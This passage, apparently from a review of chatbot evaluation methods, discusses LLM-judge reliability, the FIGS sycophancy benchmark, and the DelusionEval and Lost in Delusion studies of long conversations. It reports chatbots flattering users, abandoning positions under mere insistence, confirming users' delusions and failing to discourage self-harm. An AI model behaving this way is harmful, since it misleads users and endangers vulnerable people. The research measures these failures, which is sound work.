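Such close averages don't show that the two readings agreed on individual conversations, because differences in both directions cancel out. How close the averages are also depends on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 as the judge, the weakest chatbot, Cosmo-3B, scored 3.40 for its replies but 2.89 for its conversations, while GPT-4o scored 8.04 for its replies and 8.28 for its conversations. Gemini's whole-conversation scores therefore separated good chatbots from bad ones more sharply.

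Three trained annotators, all graduate-level researchers, rated 70 of the conversations with the same instructions as the judge. The table shows the reliability of their average rating and its Spearman correlation with GPT-4o's scores.

| Quality | Reliability of the annotators' average | Correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.38 |
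| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Annotators were as reliable on ethical guidance as on tone, which doesn't support Deng and colleagues' explanation that the low result for ethical guidance is partly due to people agreeing less on ethical questions. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the correlation only from 0.34 to 0.34 / √0.69 = 0.41. With 70 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, so the judge's true performance is uncertain. It was probably worse on ethical guidance than on empathy.

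Some of the most gradual failures also occur in ethical guidance. In one of the researchers' examples, an assistant first says that the user's behaviour is no huge deal, two replies later demands that the user take full responsibility, and then offers to go to the manager and apologise itself. A judge has to compare the replies to notice the contradiction. In other conversations, the assistant half agrees each time the user plays down the harm, for instance conceding that one broken vase may not matter much.

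To count such failures, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 2,980 conversations, half of them without the planned escalation. The escalation raised the share of conversations with at least one failure from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o therefore averaged 7.8 out of 10 even though most of its conversations contained a failure. Three people reviewed 100 of the labels and found 92% appropriate by majority vote, but they often disagreed about which labels were wrong (kappa 0.26).

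### Scoring the change itself

Some recent tests use rubrics that account for how a chatbot's replies change during a conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them without good reason. A simulated user sends five messages and adapts its pressure to the replies. An LLM judge then gives the whole transcript one score from 1 (pass) to 4. The worst moment determines the score, and a later apology or caveat doesn't improve it. A chatbot that repeats an unjustified endorsement after the user pushes back gets a 4.

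Under the rubric, a chatbot should change its position in response to new evidence but not mere insistence. In the running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot fails if it first says that the motive is unknown and then agrees with the team lead because they insist. It also fails if it doesn't change its mind after the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate. Under the same rules, helping the man write to his neighbour would be a failure, because he had only insisted.

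The judge's sycophancy scores had a weighted kappa of 0.75 with the median rating of three people. Those people agreed with one another at 0.60, though a median is less noisy than a single rating. On a separate set of transcripts that one person rated, the judge's agreement with that person was 0.63.

With an ordinary prompt, chatbots failed in anywhere from 26.2% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 49.2%. These rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that had already made another model fail.

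Of the failures that the judge quoted, 94% came after the first reply. This is weaker evidence of a gradual build-up than it seems, because 80% would come after the first reply if failures were equally likely in all five. Also, the most common failure was abandoning a position under pressure, which a chatbot can't do before it has taken one. But a test with a single question would have missed nearly all of these failures.

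FIGS also separately scores how well the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, which can get worse in ways a sycophancy score alone would miss. When the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on long conversations with real users. It uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. At each user message in an excerpt, the chatbot under test reads the original conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. An LLM judge, which also reads the preceding messages, checks the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. In earlier tests, the judge's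 method had only moderate agreement with people (a kappa of 0.57).

When the researchers gave chatbots 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Excerpts from near the start of a chat don't have 350 earlier messages, so part of the rise could come from a different mix of conversations. In a separate analysis, each 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often earlier replies had shown that behaviour.

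Because this is static evaluation, it measures how readily a chatbot continues another chatbot's harmful behaviour, not whether it would have started that behaviour itself. The excerpts were also chosen for their harmful content. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, 86.2% of which showed delusion-related behaviour. When GPT-4o was run again on the same excerpts, the rate was 50.3%.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used live simulated conversations of 16 turns and a matched control. The same simulated person becomes increasingly distressed in both versions but has a delusional belief in only one. An LLM judge scored each turn, with up to three earlier turns as context. Its agreement with trained annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 to 0.82 on three safety measures but only 0.31 to 0.55 on four measures of empathy.

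Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53 to 61% for three smaller open models. The models recognised distress about equally well in both versions, but were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help in the delusional one. The failures correlated with how much of the user's false premise the chatbot had already accepted, not with how warmly it had responded. A judge that sees only a few turns may miss when that acceptance began.

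People find these conversations hard to grade too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one human grader at first took ChatGPT's elaborate language as reinforcing a delusion, but on a closer reading found that it kept repeating the same content. In another case, a single sentence both steered the user away from a delusion and reinforced it.
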